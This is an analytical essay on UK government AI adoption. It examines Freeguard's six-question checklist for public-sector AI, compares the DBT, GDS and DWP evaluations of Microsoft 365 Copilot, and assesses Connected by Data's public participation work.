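Ministers didn't use the name Humphrey in the update, and they discussed only one of the five original tools, Minute. It supported 1,000 officials in 22 local authorities, and the local government department was developing it into a service for every council. Ministers reported how many officials used Minute, but not how accurate its summaries were or how much time officials spent correcting them. Consult was still in limited testing in September 2026, 20 months after ministers promised the package to all civil servants "soon".

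Since January 2026, the government's AI Commercial Strategy has given priority to buying new tools from the market, and a team within i.AI now acts as a single point of contact for companies. This follows Clifford's advice to be a better customer and makes the government less likely to build another tool like Redbox.

Sohi, who works in GDS, is the first government chief AI officer. Six months into the job, he told a technology conference that there was "a bit of a chasm between our ambition and where we are", Trendall reported for Civil Service World.

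## Six questions to ask of any government AI project

Freeguard also turned his doubts about government AI into a checklist. He wrote it for The House, a magazine for MPs and peers, as *How To Avoid Concreting Cowpats (And Other AI BS)*. The article doesn't mention the Plan or Humphrey. He meant readers to use the checklist to question public sector leaders who promise to revolutionise the state, as well as companies selling tools.

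The article is undated. It cites the Department for Business and Trade's *Microsoft 365 Copilot pilot* (2025), an evaluation published on 28 August, and Freeguard (2025) shared the article again on Bluesky on 12 November, so it appeared between those dates.

Freeguard begins with an event he chaired in 2018, where three panellists defined AI. One described machines that use large quantities of data to understand the present and predict the future. Another called it applied statistics, and the third said "AI is magic". He thinks ministers and technology companies still benefit from the third answer, because people who see AI as magic ask fewer questions about it.

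### The checklist

Freeguard's first question is what kind of AI is being offered. Since ChatGPT, people have often used the term to mean generative AI, but it also covers machine learning and office automation that government has used for years. More recently, it has come to include agents. Freeguard complains that people define AI by its resemblance to human intelligence rather than by what it does, and that they often stop calling a system AI once it works. He tells buyers to make the seller explain in detail how the system works.

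Next he asks what problem the buyer wants to solve and whether AI will solve it. Officials who add AI to a bad process may only do the wrong things faster, which he calls "concreting cowpats". The phrase, which suggests making a mess permanent, is probably a play on "paving the cow paths", an old computing expression for automating a process without redesigning it. The point follows from his earlier distinction between digitisation and transformation.

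Freeguard accepts that some of the tools officials are piloting may help. But if a team's real problem is poor processes, misaligned incentives or a lack of money, people or time, he wants the team to fix that first. This is too strict about people and time, since an understaffed team may be the one that needs a quicker way to write up meetings. A better reason for caution, given in Public Digital's *PD Newsletter #104*, is that when AI makes a service easier to use, more people may ask for help than the institution can handle.

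Freeguard then asks for evidence that the system works. He describes many AI technologies as "still nascent" and says nobody yet knows how they will fit into the way people work. His main warnings come from older systems. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government used averages of people's annual income to demand repayment of welfare debts that many didn't owe. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. He also mentions the algorithm behind England's exam grades in 2020, when the pandemic prevented exams, and the Post Office's Horizon software.

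None of these systems was generative AI, and Horizon wasn't AI at all. The scandals are good evidence of what happens when an institution trusts its computers over the people who complain about them, but they offer little evidence about whether a chatbot can summarise a report.

Freeguard asks where the data comes from, who is missing from it and who appears too often. His examples are facial recognition that makes errors with people who aren't white, and recruitment software that discriminates against women and people from ethnic minorities. He also asks whether the people whose work AI companies scraped had any say or were paid.

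On accountability, Freeguard asks whether outsiders can see what data a system uses, how somebody can challenge a decision, and whether the system is legal. The Child Poverty Action Group, for instance, questioned whether the digital systems for Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, complied with the law. Freeguard thinks officials already have plenty of guidance, including the government's AI Playbook and its standard for publishing details of algorithms.

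Freeguard also includes five questions that the Labour politician Tony Benn put to powerful people. Benn asked what power they had, where they got it, in whose interests they used it, to whom they were accountable and "how can we get rid of you?" Freeguard uses them to argue that AI is a political matter, because the companies and assumptions behind these systems shape public services. Benn's last question is especially useful to ask about suppliers, because voters can't remove a software company as they can a minister, and a department that has organised its daily work around one product may struggle to stop using it.

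The last question is whether anyone has asked the people affected what they think. Freeguard cites a Tony Blair Institute report that called low public trust a "serious problem" for the adoption of AI. This was probably *What the UK Thinks About AI: Building Public Trust to Accelerate Adoption*. According to Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2025–26*, that paper echoed Connected by Data's arguments without citing the group. Freeguard wants more than public trust, and thinks the public should help decide how government uses AI and "indeed, whether" it should.

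He also gives a practical reason to ask these questions. He writes that Deaf organisations challenged the shortcomings of a sign language AI system and saved the public sector money, but he doesn't name the system or say how much they saved.

### What the Copilot trials found

Freeguard cites evidence from only one trial of generative AI, the Department for Business and Trade's evaluation of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs. He says the department found some time savings but "no increase in productivity", and adds that some tasks took longer and that officials did others only because they had Copilot.

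The full report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), covers 1,000 licences that staff held from October to December 2024. About 70% went to volunteers, and the department allocated the rest at random. Analysts asked licence holders to keep a one-week diary of how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. They received 300 usable diaries, 82% of them from volunteers.

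The saving was the difference between the two times. If an official didn't use Copilot's output, or wouldn't have done the task without Copilot, the analysts counted all the time spent as a loss. This is a strict test, because it gives extra work no value. It turned an average saving of 1.5 hours on generating an image into a loss of half an hour. Even so, officials saved an average of 1.3 hours on drafting a document, 0.7 hours on a meeting summary and 0.2 hours on an email. They broke even on presentations and lost 0.6 hours on scheduling.

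Analysts also watched eleven officials do set tasks. Those with Copilot took under 13 minutes on average to summarise reports, against more than 41 minutes for those without it, and their summaries were better. But Copilot users were slower and less accurate at analysing data in Excel. Each group had just two or three people, so these results are only suggestive.

The department didn't find "robust evidence" that the time saved was improving productivity, but it said this "was not a key aim" of the evaluation and that it had collected little data on it. Colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement, but analysts interviewed only six of them. Freeguard therefore overstates the result by treating a lack of evidence as a finding of no increase. The slower and additional tasks don't explain the result, because the analysts had already deducted the time those tasks took and still found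 savings on most kinds of work. Some officials said they used the saved time for more strategic work, and others spent it on training or a lunchtime walk.

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) was much more positive. GDS trialled 20,000 licences in 12 organisations over the same three months, and reported an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year. The two studies overlap because the Department for Business and Trade was one of the 12 organisations (Thomas and Woolgar, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*, 2025).

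Near the end of the trial, GDS asked users to choose a range for the time they usually saved each day, then averaged the midpoints. It had 7,115 survey responses and didn't deduct time for unused or additional work. It reported that 63% of users believed their productivity would fall without Copilot, but it couldn't establish how they had spent the time they saved.

The studies' findings on time saved are closer than their conclusions suggest. Multiplying the business department's average saving for each kind of task by the number of times that task appears in the diaries gives roughly 600 hours for 300 people in a week, or about 25 minutes per person per working day. This is almost the same as GDS's figure, though the calculation is rough and the department warns against comparing its results with those of other departments. The main difference seems to be that GDS accepted users' own opinions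 of their productivity, while the business department looked for evidence other than time saved.

A later study, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), has a stronger design. It compared 1,716 users with 2,535 staff who had no licence, adjusted for differences such as job role and enthusiasm for AI, and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. The figures still rely on what staff reported, and licences went to volunteers and people their colleagues had nominated. The study didn't include Jobcentre staff or other frontline workers.

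Together, the three trials make it likely that Copilot saved office staff about 20 minutes a day. None of them measured whether the public got a better or cheaper service as a result, so the doubt behind Freeguard's summary is reasonable, though his wording is too strong.

### The other questions applied to Copilot

Freeguard used Copilot as an example only when discussing whether AI works. The answers below to his other five questions are not his own, and draw mostly on the same evaluations.

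Copilot is easy to classify as a language model with access to its user's work files, but business department staff still confused it with Copilot Chat, a separate Microsoft chatbot. Many who were unsure of the rules used Copilot less than they could have. Freeguard's advice to "get granular" would have helped them.

The trials had no single problem to solve. GDS wanted to understand "the value that an AI tool such as M365 Copilot would bring", so it began with the tool rather than a problem, which Freeguard objects to. Beginning with the tool did reveal benefits that a project based on the department's known problems might have overlooked. Neurodivergent officials were more likely than others to recommend Copilot, and one with ADHD said it had "levelled the playing field". An official with a hearing disability could relax in meetings without fear of missing something.

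Copilot can search any file its user has permission to open, and GDS warned that this may expose old mistakes in how those permissions were set. Policy teams also found that it worked poorly when their sources contained conflicting opinions.

Accountability was clearer in principle than in practice. GDS concluded that Copilot needed human oversight at all times, but some business department staff hadn't read the security guidance, and some checked output less carefully when they didn't plan to share it. Microsoft also added features and renamed part of the product during the GDS trial, and some departments had trouble keeping up. The supplier's ability to change the tool mid-trial is an uncomfortable answer to Benn's question about who holds the power.

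In these trials, departments asked Copilot's users for their opinions at length but didn't ask the public. That hardly matters for an internal email, but it would matter if officials used Copilot to summarise somebody's benefit appeal.

Staff have had less say in AI adoption more generally. In a survey of 2,000 civil service managers, reported in *Civil servants can build better services through AI* (Otto, 2026), 29% said they had been consulted on AI at work and 66% wanted more involvement in how their department adopts it. Most (62%) expected AI to improve how their department serves the public. The survey was part of a report by the Fabian Society (2026), a left-wing think tank. The FDA, a civil service union with an obvious interest in consultation, supported the report. Freeguard is among the outside experts thanked in it.

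### How far "nascent" still applies

AI has improved a great deal since Freeguard wrote the article. By late 2026, the leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Probation officers used Justice Transcribe to summarise more than 150,000 meetings between October 2025 and February 2026, according to Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?*. "Nascent" is now a poor description of transcription or AI coding tools. The Copilot trials tested a 2024 product, so their poor spreadsheet results may well be out of date.

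This mostly affects his question about whether AI works, because the answer can be out of date within months. A department that relies on an old trial could reject a tool that now works well.

His questions about process, accountability and consent apply even when the technology works well. In the Robodebt case, flawless arithmetic would still have produced false debts, because an annual average can't show what somebody earned in a particular fortnight. Greater capability also makes accountability harder, because an official can read a draft email before sending it, but an AI agent may take many steps before anyone checks them. The public may also not want a system that works well, and some people would object more to facial recognition if it never made a mistake.

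### Bringing the public in

Freeguard's alternative is public participation, which he has mostly pursued with Connected by Data. The group's best-known example is the People's Panel on AI, which he recommended in his essay. According to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI* (2023), the Sortition Foundation was to choose the members by lottery. The members followed the AI Fringe events around the Bletchley summit and questioned experts. Professional facilitators helped them agree on recommendations, which the members presented on 3 November 2023.

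The Panel did get attention. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (2023) quotes Antony Walker, deputy chief executive of the industry group techUK, saying that "we haven't heard enough from the people". The AI Fringe gave the Panel a chapter in its final report, alongside chapters on academia, civil society and industry. But Connected by Data was on that report's editorial team, and neither the quote nor the chapter shows that a minister or company changed a decision.

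In July 2024, the group started a community of practice for people who involve the public in data and AI projects. The community brought public servants together with charities, companies and academics to discuss common problems in confidence (Connected by Data, 2024). At a meeting in October 2025, the Royal Academy of Engineering described its People's AI Stewardship Summits.

Freeguard's signed writing from 2026 records the end of this project. *Power and participation in public tech* (Freeguard, 2026) summarises a conference attended by more than 70 people at the Mechanics Institute in Manchester on 6 March. Five days later the community held its "final (at least for now)" meeting, as Freeguard described it in *Data and AI public engagement* (2026). According to Connected by Data's *Data and AI Public Engagement Community of Practice* (2026), the Mohn Westlake Foundation funded the work,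 and the project had ended by June after seventeen community events.

The clearest sign of practical influence is a modest one, a toolkit from the Office for Statistics Regulation on involving the public in official statistics. Freeguard welcomed it in November 2025 and said that a workshop with Connected by Data had helped with it. A regulator's guidance can reach many public bodies, but the workshop's contribution is Freeguard's own account, and it doesn't show that any of those bodies has changed its statistics.

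Participation also takes time and money, which is awkward for ministers who want quick savings from AI. Connected by Data (2024) replied that a panel "isn't free" but costs little compared with the event it accompanies. That argument is persuasive for an international summit but much less so for a council buying a cheap transcription tool. A sensible compromise would be to keep panels for systems that can seriously harm people and to consult staff and a few users about the rest.

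The group also conceded that its approach may not make the public "decision makers", only voices that influence policymakers. That is a serious limit. Sub-postmasters complained about Horizon for years while the Post Office kept defending it, so a panel would have helped them little unless someone with power over the system had to act on what the panel said.
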